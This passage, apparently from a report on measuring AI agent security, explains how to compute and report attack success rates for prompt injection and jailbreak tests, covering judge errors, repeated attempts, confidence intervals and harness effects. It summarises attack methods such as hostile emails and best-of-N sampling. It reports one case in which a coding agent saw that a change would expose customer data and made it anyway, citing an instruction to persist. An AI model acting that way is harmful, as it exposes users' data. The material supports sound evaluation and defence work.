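False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose attacks on the email assistant succeed 1% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%. In 1,000 runs, the judge would flag 9 of the 10 real successes and about 30 of the 990 failures. The observed rate would be 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged runs would be real successes. A defence that stopped every attack would lower the observed rate only from 3.9% to 3%, so it would appear to have little effect.

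With these error rates, the same judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true success rate of about 23% (3/13). It reports too many successes below that rate and too few above it, so it can make a robust system look worse than it is and a weak system look better.

Repeated attempts make false positives even more damaging. If an attack can never succeed, but the judge has an independent 3% chance of wrongly marking each attempt as a success, the chance of at least one false positive in 25 attempts is 53% (1 − 0.97^25). ASR@25 could then be above 50% for an agent that was never successfully attacked. In practice, a judge's errors on similar runs are unlikely to be independent, so the effect may be smaller.

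*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges' verdicts on chatbot attacks with 6,642 human labels. The labels covered replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and the tested judges' average accuracy on these replies was only slightly better than chance. False positives especially inflated the measured success of an attack that generates many variations and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful. Because the sample included only flagged replies, the results don't show how often judges miss real harm, and accuracy would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of replies. But an evaluator who uses a judge to select attacks should use a different judge, or people, to score the final result.

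### Correcting the rate

Evaluators can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this is (3.87% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The evaluators estimate the two error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of runs that both people and the judge have labelled.

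The correction works poorly when the observed rate is close to the FPR. If the FPR in the example were 2% instead of 3%, the estimate would be 2.1%. If it were 4%, the estimate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. A small calibration set doesn't measure the FPR precisely enough to solve this problem. If the judge wrongly flags 3 of 100 failed attacks, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%, and the corrected success rate could be between zero and about 3%.

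The correction also works poorly when the judge barely distinguishes successes from failures, because the denominator, TPR − FPR, is then small. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 30%, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 3.3 points in the corrected rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of this difference, so halving the difference quadruples the variance.

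Using the same error rates for two systems is risky too. Fiedler studied judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the gap between the true and false positive rates was 38 percentage points on one model's answers but only 9 on the other's. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both, a correction ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The study used exam questions rather than attacks, but agents also write differently, so a judge's errors can vary between them too.

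When successes are rare, it is usually better for people to check every run the judge flags. In the 1,000-run example, that means reading 39 transcripts, which would remove most of the false positives but wouldn't reveal the successes the judge missed. A random sample of unflagged runs would be unlikely to contain any, so the evaluators could test the judge on transcripts of varied attacks that they know succeeded. If they do neither, the report needs to state a limitation such as "We didn't measure the judge's error rates. At a success rate this low, most of the counted successes could be mistakes, and the judge may also have missed some real successes."

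### When a low rate reflects inability

An agent can look safe because it is incompetent, even when every outcome is judged correctly. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots, and no model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any setting. Yet GPT-6 Astra's overall attack success rate rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 75% at medium and 94% at high. The lower rates are therefore better explained by failure to complete the harmful tasks than by caution.

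Suppose an agent can do only 40 of 100 tasks and causes harm in 4 of the 100. Its harm rate is 4% across all tasks, but if all four harmful runs are among the 40 tasks it can do, the rate is 10% where it had a real opportunity to do harm. A new model that can do 80 of the tasks and causes harm at the same 10% rate would do so in about 8. A report should give both rates, because the 4% describes what the agent did in this test and the 10% is a better guide to what might happen after an upgrade.

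Evaluators identify the 40 tasks by running capability controls, which are matched harmless versions of each hostile task in the same configuration. In the email test, the control could be the same inbox with an ordinary advertisement in place of the attacker's email. Evaluators then calculate the attack success rate only over tasks whose harmless version the agent completed. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs every task with a harmless version in this way.

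The weakness of this method is that an agent can fail the harmless version of a task by refusing work it is able to do. Suppose 15 of the 60 excluded tasks involve payments, which the agent always refuses to handle. If it also refused the hostile versions, counting those tasks would lower the rate from 10% to about 7% (4 of 55). Excluding tasks can also make the agent look safer, because any harm it did in their hostile versions would no longer count. In either case, the 10% doesn't cover payments, and a buyer who sees only that figure wouldn't know that the agent is useless for payments. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that failing the harmless version doesn't show whether the agent was unable or unwilling to do the task. Evaluators should report how many tasks they excluded and read enough of the failed transcripts to estimate how many were refusals.

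*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports a simpler measure, the attack success rate among runs in which the agent completed the user's original task. This needs no extra tasks, but it can be badly misleading if a successful attack stops the agent from completing the original task. In the first section's ten runs of the email assistant, five contained the attack, and it succeeded in two. The attacker's aim was to hide an urgent email, so the user didn't get a correct list of urgent mail in either of those two runs. The attack success rate among attacked runs with a correct list is therefore zero. A harmless twin avoids this problem because the attack can't affect whether the agent completes it.

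### Benign utility and false alarms

Reporting benign utility can change which defence looks better. Suppose attacks on an undefended assistant succeed 10% of the time and its benign utility is 80%. Filter A cuts attack success to 2% but reduces benign utility to 50%. Filter B cuts attack success only to 4% but leaves benign utility at 79%. If a report gave only the attack success rates, filter A would look better, though many firms would soon switch it off because the assistant would complete far fewer ordinary tasks.

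Evaluators should measure benign utility on the same legitimate tasks with the defence on and off. They should also report how often the user's task succeeds during an attack, because a defence that ends the run at the first sign of an attack stops the attacker but leaves the user's task unfinished. The definition of utility also matters. *TAMAS* measures utility as the average share of the necessary tools that the agents call successfully. An assistant that opens the mailbox, reads the messages and sorts them but fails to send the summary would score 75%, even though the user never received the summary.

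The report should state the false alarm rate on legitimate mail separately, because even a low rate can block many messages. Suppose the firm receives 3,000 emails a month, 50 of them hostile. A filter that catches 90% of hostile mail and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 45 hostile emails and 59 legitimate ones. More than half of the blocked emails would be legitimate, and one of them could be the notice about the tender deadline. In a test with 100 hostile and 100 legitimate emails, the same filter would block 90 hostile emails and 2 legitimate ones, so almost all the blocked emails would be hostile. A buyer who knows the false alarm rate can apply it to the firm's own volume of mail.

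Baek and colleagues also recommend reporting a defence's overhead, such as extra model calls, delays and requests for human help. Only 7 of the 22 attack studies they examined tested a concrete defence. If a report on a defence leaves out benign utility, the limitation could read: "We didn't test legitimate tasks with the filter on. The attack success rate may have fallen partly because the assistant did less work, and we don't know how much legitimate mail the filter would block."

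## Reading an attack success rate and its uncertainty

An attack success rate depends on which attempts evaluators divide the successes by. In the prompt injection competition, successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted for judging. Participants saw the agent's response before they submitted an attempt, so they probably left out most of the obvious failures. The 12.8% therefore depends partly on how well they could recognise a success.

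The 3.2% rate has a different weakness, which is that Dziemian and colleagues count as failures all 203,954 attempts that participants didn't submit, though nobody judged them. Participants were competing for prize money, so they had good reason to submit their successes. But if 1% of the unjudged attempts had worked, the rate would be 3.9%.

### Four rates from the same 50 runs

Evaluators also have to decide how to combine several attempts at the same task. Suppose they test the email assistant on ten tasks, trying each of five hostile emails (A to E) once per task. Email A works on tasks 1, 2 and 3, B on task 1, C on task 3, D on task 4, and E on none.

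| What the evaluators calculate | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the 50 runs in which the attack succeeds | 12% |
| Share of tasks on which at least one email works (ASR@5) | 40% |
| Share of tasks on which the best single email works | 30% |
| Share of tasks on which every email works | 0% |

Any of these could appear in a report as "the attack success rate." Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define the term ambiguously, and that "Top-1" means the second calculation in some papers and the third in others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the fourth, which requires all the attempts to succeed. This is a sensible measure of an attack's reliability, but it falls as the number of attempts grows, while ASR@k rises. A buyer who confused the two would think that an attacker who tries more times is less likely to succeed.

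The right calculation depends on the attacker. The 12% applies to an attacker who sends one of the five emails at random, and the 40% applies to one who can send all five. The 30% applies to an attacker who sends everyone the same email, but it is probably too high because the evaluators picked email A after seeing the results. They should choose the best email on one set of tasks and measure its success rate on another.

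Readers also need the number of attempts to interpret a rate per task. In the competition, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and made an average of about 530 attempts per scenario against it. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 scenarios, but made an average of only about 325 attempts per scenario. The extra attempts probably explain little of this large gap, but they could easily reverse a small one.

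### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability that the threat model defines. Evaluators must specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and how often, conditions such as what the attacker knows, and a rule for combining attempts. For the email assistant, the probability could be the chance that a rival can hide a deadline by sending one email, with no feedback.

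Comparing two attack success rates is valid only if the probabilities behind them are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately. A larger sample can't make up for failing either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. That comparison wouldn't be evidence for the new treatment, however many patients took part.

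They found a similar mismatch in a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Llama 2, a chatbot model from 2023. For the first attack, the testers generated 392 responses to each harmful request (8 under each of 49 sampling settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for judging. For the second, they generated a single response. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent responses succeeded. The first attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

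Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone could succeed. They sent a version of Llama 2 the original requests from another study, with no attack added, and sampled 50 responses to each at a very high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60% on this model. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. But the baseline in the original study was a single response per request, so the attacks got credit for successes that repetition alone might have produced.

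A lenient judge could explain some of this effect, but probably not all of it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 another 50 harmful requests, again without an attack. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under each of three automated judges. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge, and about 42% in an informal manual check.

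In the same study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks on another old model. One attack rewrites the request and the other wraps it in a story. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 responses, compared with 32% for the story attack with one. When both were limited to five responses, the story attack had a success rate of 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not fully explain the reversal. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

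These tests used old chatbots, but the lesson about method applies equally to agents. Suppose company A reports that attacks succeed in 2% of runs, and company B reports that 10% of hostile emails succeed at least once in ten runs. B's assistant could still be the safer one. If a hostile email has an independent 1% chance of success in each run against it, the email will succeed at least once in ten runs 9.6% of the time. An evaluator who claims that an attack's sophistication matters should also try a plain hostile email the same number of times.

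Differences in the tasks can also make a comparison unfair. In the competition, three models couldn't process images, so participants attacked them in only 29 scenarios, none of which had the agent operate a computer through its screen. Participants did attack Gemini 2.5 Pro in those screen-based scenarios, and 16.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini would still have the highest overall rate without the screen-based scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

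Even when tasks and attempts match, a rate can fail the second condition, accurate measurement, because the judge makes errors or the tasks are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities that an earlier study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's rules. Answering would have clearly broken the rules for only one request. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

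### How a 2% rate grows with repeated attempts

If an attack on one task has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. To get ASR@k for a whole test, evaluators calculate this chance for each task and then average the results. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead can give a very different answer. The table shows three ways attacks on 100 tasks could have an average success rate of 2%.

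| Chance of success per attempt | Average over one attempt | ASR@25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every task | 2% | 40% |
| 20% on ten tasks, zero on the rest | 2% | 10% |
| 100% on two tasks, zero on the rest | 2% | 2% |

In the first case, an attacker who keeps trying is a threat on every task. In the third, retrying does not help the attacker, but the assistant fails every time on two tasks, and the developer may be able to fix those failures. A reader given only the 2% cannot tell these cases apart.

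Real agents often fall between the extremes. In *DUMA-Bench*, Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task, including tasks such as answering customers and handling email. Their figures for agents working with a simulated user imply that an agent broke a security rule in 27.8% of runs, and at least once in five runs on 40.4% of tasks. If every task had carried the same 27.8% risk, the second figure would have been about 80%. The failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as in CAISI's hijacking tests.

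Evaluators can estimate ASR@k directly if they ran each task at least *k* times. Suppose an attack succeeded in 1 of 10 runs on a task. Half of all groups of five runs include the successful one, so the estimate of ASR@5 for that task is 50%. In general, with *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Putting the observed 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%, and this method underestimates ASR@5 on average.

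Predicting the success rate over more attempts than were tested requires stronger assumptions. An attack with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees 100 failures and records the task as having zero risk will badly underestimate ASR@1000, the success rate when an attacker gets 1,000 attempts.

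Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this by assuming that the success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the successes and failures on every task and then predict the rate after *N* attempts from the rate after *n*:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

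The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and determines how quickly the share of tasks with no successful attack falls as the number of attempts increases. For example, if ASR@100 is 40% and α is 0.3, the predicted ASR@1000 is 70%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests to two chatbots. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the method that treats observed rates as exact. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

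With any positive α, the formula predicts a success rate that approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that can always produce the harmful text, but an email assistant without permission to send mail cannot leak the mailbox by email, however many attempts are made. Evaluators should leave attacks that the agent's permissions make impossible out of the fit and report them separately.

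A reviewer should ask for a short table of the number of runs and successes on each task, which needn't include any attack text. The table lets the reader calculate ASR@k for any number of attempts up to the number tested, and see whether the successes include the most harmful tasks. It also provides most of what the reader needs to work out how uncertain the rate is.

### What zero successes can rule out

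In Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude Code's auto mode, none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded, across 72 scenarios run ten times each. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. At any higher rate, zero successes would be less than 5% likely.

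The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.42% with 720 independent attempts and 4.1% with 72. The first figure is correct only if ten runs of one scenario provide as much evidence as single runs of ten different scenarios. If the same scenario always has the same outcome, the nine repeats add no evidence and the second figure applies. Because every attack failed, we can't estimate from these results how strongly the outcomes of repeated runs are correlated.

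The 4.1% figure is safer to quote because it requires fewer assumptions. It is an upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed, so it is also an upper bound on the success rate per attempt. It may be far above the true rate for a single attempt, though. For a firm that receives 50 similar hostile emails a month, a rate of 0.42% would mean about one success every five months, and 4.1% would mean about two a month.

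Rates slightly above zero are uncertain for the same reason. The email assistant's 4 successes in 200 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5% if the runs are independent. (If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.) But the 200 runs used only 20 hostile emails. If one of those emails produced all four successes, the evaluators found one effective email in 20, and the 95% interval for the share of similar emails that work is roughly 0.1% to 25%.

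### Why new tasks are worth more than repeated runs

When runs of the same task tend to have the same result, they form a *cluster*, and the usual formulas make the evidence look stronger than it is. The *design effect* measures the size of this overstatement. With *m* runs per task, it is 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where the correlation ρ is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits this formula to the statistician Kish. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent runs.

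Suppose evaluators run each of 100 tasks five times, and the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, so the 500 runs give about as much information as 119 independent runs. If the observed success rate is 10%, the 95% interval is about 5.4 percentage points either side, instead of the 2.6 that 500 independent runs would give. Running each task 50 times would take ten times as many runs but raise the effective number only to about 124, and no number of repeats can raise it above 125 (100/0.8). Adding twenty new tasks would narrow the interval more than thousands of extra runs of the old ones.

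A correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same task is high but plausible. In *DUMA-Bench*, 72.2% of runs were safe. Two runs of the same task would both be safe 52.1% of the time (0.722²) if their outcomes were independent, and 72.2% of the time if their outcomes always matched. Both were actually safe 66.6% of the time, which is 72% of the way from 52.1% to 72.2%, so the correlation (ρ) is about 0.72.

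The simplest way to avoid overcounting is to average the runs of each task and then calculate the uncertainty from those averages. But tasks can be related too. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents act illegally under EU law, has 600 requests made by varying 60 originals, and it runs each request ten times. It averages the ten runs and then treats the 60 originals as clusters. Treating all 6,000 runs as independent would probably give an interval that was far too narrow.

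Attempts also cluster by attacker, because people reuse their ideas. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents using ordinary tools, about as narrow as if every attempt were independent. Each participant made an average of 585 attempts. A correlation of only 0.01 between one person's attempts would give a design effect of 6.8 and widen the interval around the overall 3.2% success rate from about ±0.07 to ±0.17 percentage points. The true design effect is probably larger, since a few participants made many of the attempts. Even ±0.17 is narrow, but many agent tests have far fewer attempts and attackers.

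*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar calculation for checking a judge against human labels. With 400 labelled texts, a true performance of 90% and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, the interval is ±4.3 points if the texts come in clusters of 10 and ±9.3 points if the clusters are of 50.

The standard corrections are unreliable when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that they tend to give intervals that are too narrow, and that benchmarks often draw on only 2 to 10 sources. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that about 50 clusters are needed. If three people wrote the 1,000 hostile emails used in an evaluation, and each has a recognisable approach, there are only about three clusters. The reviewer should ask how results differ between the writers, and treat any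 interval as the minimum uncertainty.

*DUMA-Bench* shows how much the choice of cluster can matter. The overall attack success rate rose from 26.9% when agents worked alone to 41.1% when a simulated user took part. Aleksandrov and colleagues found this difference significant with Fisher's exact test, which treats the 1,960 runs in each setting as independent. With a correlation of 0.72 within clusters, the runs in each setting provide only as much information as about 505 independent runs, but the difference is still clear.

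The size of the increase on other kinds of task is much less certain. The benchmark's tasks fall into eight groups. In the marketing group, which has only three tasks, the rate rose from 2% to 62%, while in one of the email groups it fell slightly. Treating each group as one data point gives an average rise of 17 points, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 33. A reader can reasonably conclude that a simulated user made these agents less safe overall, but the rise may not be 14 points in a different business.

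Fourteen models running 35 tasks five times each would give 2,450 runs per setting, not 1,960. A reviewer should do this multiplication for any report and, if the totals don't match, ask which runs are missing and why.

### How many tasks it takes to compare two systems

Detecting a difference between two systems usually takes more tasks than people expect. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of tasks against system A and 15% against system B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard 5% significance test, evaluators need about 680 independent tasks per system. The calculation multiplies 7.85, which comes from the 80% and 5% targets, by the combined variance and divides by the squared difference:

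7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 683.

With 100 tasks per system, the chance of detecting the difference is under 20%. So if a report says two systems "showed no significant difference" on 100 tasks, one could still be considerably worse than the other. An interval for the difference is more useful because it shows which differences the test can't rule out.

Repeated runs help only a little here. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same task, the evaluators would still need about 570 tasks. Testing both systems on the same tasks can help much more, because a task that is hard to defend on one system is often hard to defend on the other. If outcomes on the two systems have a correlation of 0.5, about 350 shared tasks are enough, provided the evaluators analyse the difference on each task instead of treating the two sets of results as unrelated.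 *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can account for shared difficulty when calculating the sample size.

Distinguishing between lower rates takes even larger samples. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 tasks per system, and telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700. Few teams can write that many realistic agent tasks. Evaluators comparing two very robust systems may learn more from stronger attacks, which raise the success rates and are likely to produce larger differences.

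Comparing many systems at once can also produce false positives. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so if all 13 were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would still find about four differences on average. *evalci* applies standard corrections across every pair, including those the evaluators don't plan to mention. A report that highlights one significant difference should therefore state how many comparisons the evaluators made.

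### Performance on these tasks or on similar ones

An interval can describe the result on the 100 tasks in the test or on other tasks like them. A developer who wants to know whether a patch worked may care only about the first, but a buyer usually wants to know the second. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

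The two quantities can have the same estimate but very different intervals. In the example of the 100 tasks with five runs each, the success rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.8. If the reader cares only about these tasks, the only uncertainty is from chance differences between runs of the same task, and the 95% interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the estimate. If the tasks are a sample from a larger set, the evaluators might also have happened to pick easy or hard ones, and the interval extends 5.4 points either side. Treating the 500 runs as independent gives 2.6 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

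More runs reduce the first kind of uncertainty towards zero but hardly affect the second. A report can therefore be correct that system A did better than system B on a benchmark, yet lack good evidence that A would do better on similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the study, notes that this can happen with pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

Keller and colleagues also recommend a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. It also separates variation between questions from variation within a single question. They tested it on 22 models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions held, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. An evaluator who uses it should state and check those assumptions, since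 a badly chosen statistical model can give an interval that is narrow but wrong.

An average score doesn't show how much results vary between repeated attempts at the same question, or how much they vary between questions. NIST reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical arguments. The models were more consistent when repeating a table question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. If an attack test showed the same pattern, retrying would help an attacker less on the set where repeated attempts gave more consistent results.

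AI 800-3 concerns accuracy on ordinary questions and is harder to apply to attacks. Generalised accuracy requires the tested tasks to represent a larger set. An evaluator can describe such a set for legitimate office work, perhaps by sampling real requests. But attackers deliberately look for methods and targets that make the system fail, so even a correctly calculated average over similar attacks may be a poor guide to what a capable attacker will achieve.

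### Attacks that nobody tried

A confidence interval covers the uncertainty from testing a limited number of attacks and runs, but not the uncertainty from kinds of attack the evaluators never tried. CAISI calls the space of possible attacks written in ordinary language "enormous," and no one has a list of them to sample from at random. In its hijacking tests, the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time and a new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Thousands more runs of the standard attack would have narrowed the interval around 11% without showing that another attack could reach 81%.

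The same applies to the 4.1% upper bound for Claude Code's auto mode. Rehberger's successful attacks don't contradict it, because it covers only scenarios like the 72 that Trajectory Labs wrote. A report should therefore name the attacks that an interval covers in the same sentence as the interval. For auto mode, this could read: "We saw no successes in 72 scenarios, so the rate for similar scenarios, with attacks developed against an older model, is probably below 4.1%. We have no estimate for attacks designed for the current model."

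## Checking whether results hold across configurations and repeated runs

A buyer who reads that 2% of attacks on the email assistant succeed will probably assume that the rate would be about the same next month, if another team measured it, and on the version the firm installs. Each assumption needs a separate check. To check the first, the evaluators run the same configuration again. To check the second, another team tries to get a similar rate using the published materials. To check the third, somebody changes the model, harness, prompt, tools or safeguards and measures again. A result can pass one check and fail another. For example, attacks might succeed 2% of the time in every run with the original harness, but 20% of the time with a different one.

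### Running the same test again

An agent's results vary between runs even when nobody changes the setup. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two sets of ordinary tasks and ran each task five times. Where the model allowed it, they set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words. The outcomes still varied, partly because servers process requests in different batches, which slightly changes the rounding errors. A small difference early in a run can lead the agent to act differently later.

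Rabanser and colleagues give a task with success rate *p* a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², then average the scores over all tasks. With five runs, identical outcomes score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and the newest models didn't reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions. The study used one harness per task set and no attackers, so its results don't show how much an attack success rate varies.

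V³AST-Bench, by Feng and colleagues, provides better evidence on that. It has 212 software tasks that carry a risk of harm, such as leaking secrets or deleting protected data. In some tasks the user asks for the harmful action, and in others the hostile text is in a file, a search result or command output. Each task has a harmless twin as a capability control, and programs check what the agent did. The researchers tested 11 models in five harnesses, leaving out four of the 55 possible pairings because the harness would have discarded the model's reasoning between steps. For each of the other 51 systems, they kept four runs of every risky task and four of every twin, 86,496 runs in total.

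Their main measure is

ASR@4 = eligible tasks with harm in at least one of four runs / all eligible tasks.

A task is eligible only if the system completed its harmless twin in all four runs.

The overall share of eligible tasks that ended in harm was stable for each model, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points across the four repetitions. Results on individual tasks were less consistent. Based on the published counts, all four runs agreed for 82% of the 9,697 eligible combinations of task and system. The Princeton University researchers point out in their comment to NIST that failures that occur in some runs but not others are harder to fix.

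The number of runs also matters because outcomes are mixed. GPT-5.5 caused harm slightly more often than Qwen3.7-Max in a single run (59.9% against 59.0%), but less often over four runs (67.4% against 73.8%). One team ran all four repetitions in one study, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether another team would get the same rates a few months later.

### One model in five harnesses

The table gives ASR@4, in percent, for four of the 11 models.

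| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | not run | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |

GLM-5.3 caused harm on 58 of 204 eligible tasks (28.4%) in Mini-SWE-agent, a small research harness, and on 157 of 204 (77.0%) in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It passed 96.2% of the harmless tasks in both, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap. An accurate report of tests run only in Mini-SWE-agent could still badly mislead a company that runs the model in Codex.

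GLM-5.3 is an extreme case, though. For the median model, the highest and lowest rates were 8.7 points apart.

Smaller differences can still change a ranking. Qwen3.8-Max was safer than Claude Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent and Pi, but less safe in Claude Code and OpenCode. Of the nine models tested in both Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, GLM-5.3 was the second safest in Mini-SWE-agent and the seventh safest in Codex.

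Each system's rate also has its own denominator, because a task is excluded when the system fails its harmless twin, and each system failed a different set of twins. In OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.8's 23.7% is 42 of 177 tasks, and Qwen3.8-Max's 28.8% is 57 of 198. The two sets may have as few as 163 tasks in common. Claude Opus 4.8's rate could be lower partly because the excluded tasks include some on which it would have caused harm. A reviewer who sees a close ranking should ask for both systems' rates on the tasks whose harmless twins both completed.

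Feng and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 on 719 combinations of task and harness for which both were eligible. On 227 of them, the older model caused harm at least once and the newer one never did. The reverse happened on only seven. This matched comparison is much better evidence of an improvement than two percentages with different denominators.

### What changes when the harness changes

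Two harnesses usually differ in several ways at once, so a gap between their results doesn't show which difference caused it. Codex, unlike Mini-SWE-agent and Pi, instructs the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. In one Codex run, the user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. In its reasoning, the model recognised that this would expose customer data and considered pausing. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously, made the change and published it, although it stopped in another Codex run.

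That instruction to persist may not explain GLM-5.3's 77.0%, because the harnesses differed in other ways too. Mini-SWE-agent set GLM-5.3's temperature to zero, while the other four left it at the provider's default. GLM-5.3's rate was also 17 points higher in Pi than in Mini-SWE-agent, although neither harness tells the model to persist. Another possibility to rule out is that a harness lost the model's reasoning between steps. When the researchers tried Claude in Codex, the harness dropped the signature that lets Claude's reasoning carry over to the next step, so they excluded that pairing.

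The settings also complicate comparisons between models. Codex ran GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort, so the difference between their rates of 70.4% and 63.6% can't be attributed to the model alone. In an extra test of Claude Opus 4.8, the rate of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23% with adaptive reasoning turned on, but the temperature changed at the same time.

Readers also shouldn't take the absolute rates as estimates of how often coding agents cause harm at work. While building the tasks, the researchers tried each one on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and generally aimed for tasks where it caused harm. They also switched off the permission checks in Claude Code and the approvals and sandbox in Codex. For GLM-5.3, a fair statement of the limitations would be: "These rates apply to the listed harness versions without approval checks. The same model's rate ranged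 from 28% to 77% between harnesses, and we don't know which difference was responsible."

### A larger study with small average effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study tested six models from early 2026 on four sets of questions covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses. The first let the model call simple tools, the second added a critic that reviewed the answer, and the third split each question into parts and combined the results. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

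The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The pooled share of safe answers was 75.9% without a harness, 75.1% with tools and 75.0% with a critic. Only the harness that split questions made a large difference, lowering the share to 68.6%.

Much of that drop came from the measurement. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the harness usually lost the answer options when it split a question up. When Gringras added the options back for a sample of questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and a fifth model recovered none. This matters when judging whether the harness is unsafe, though a company that used it would still get the worse answers.

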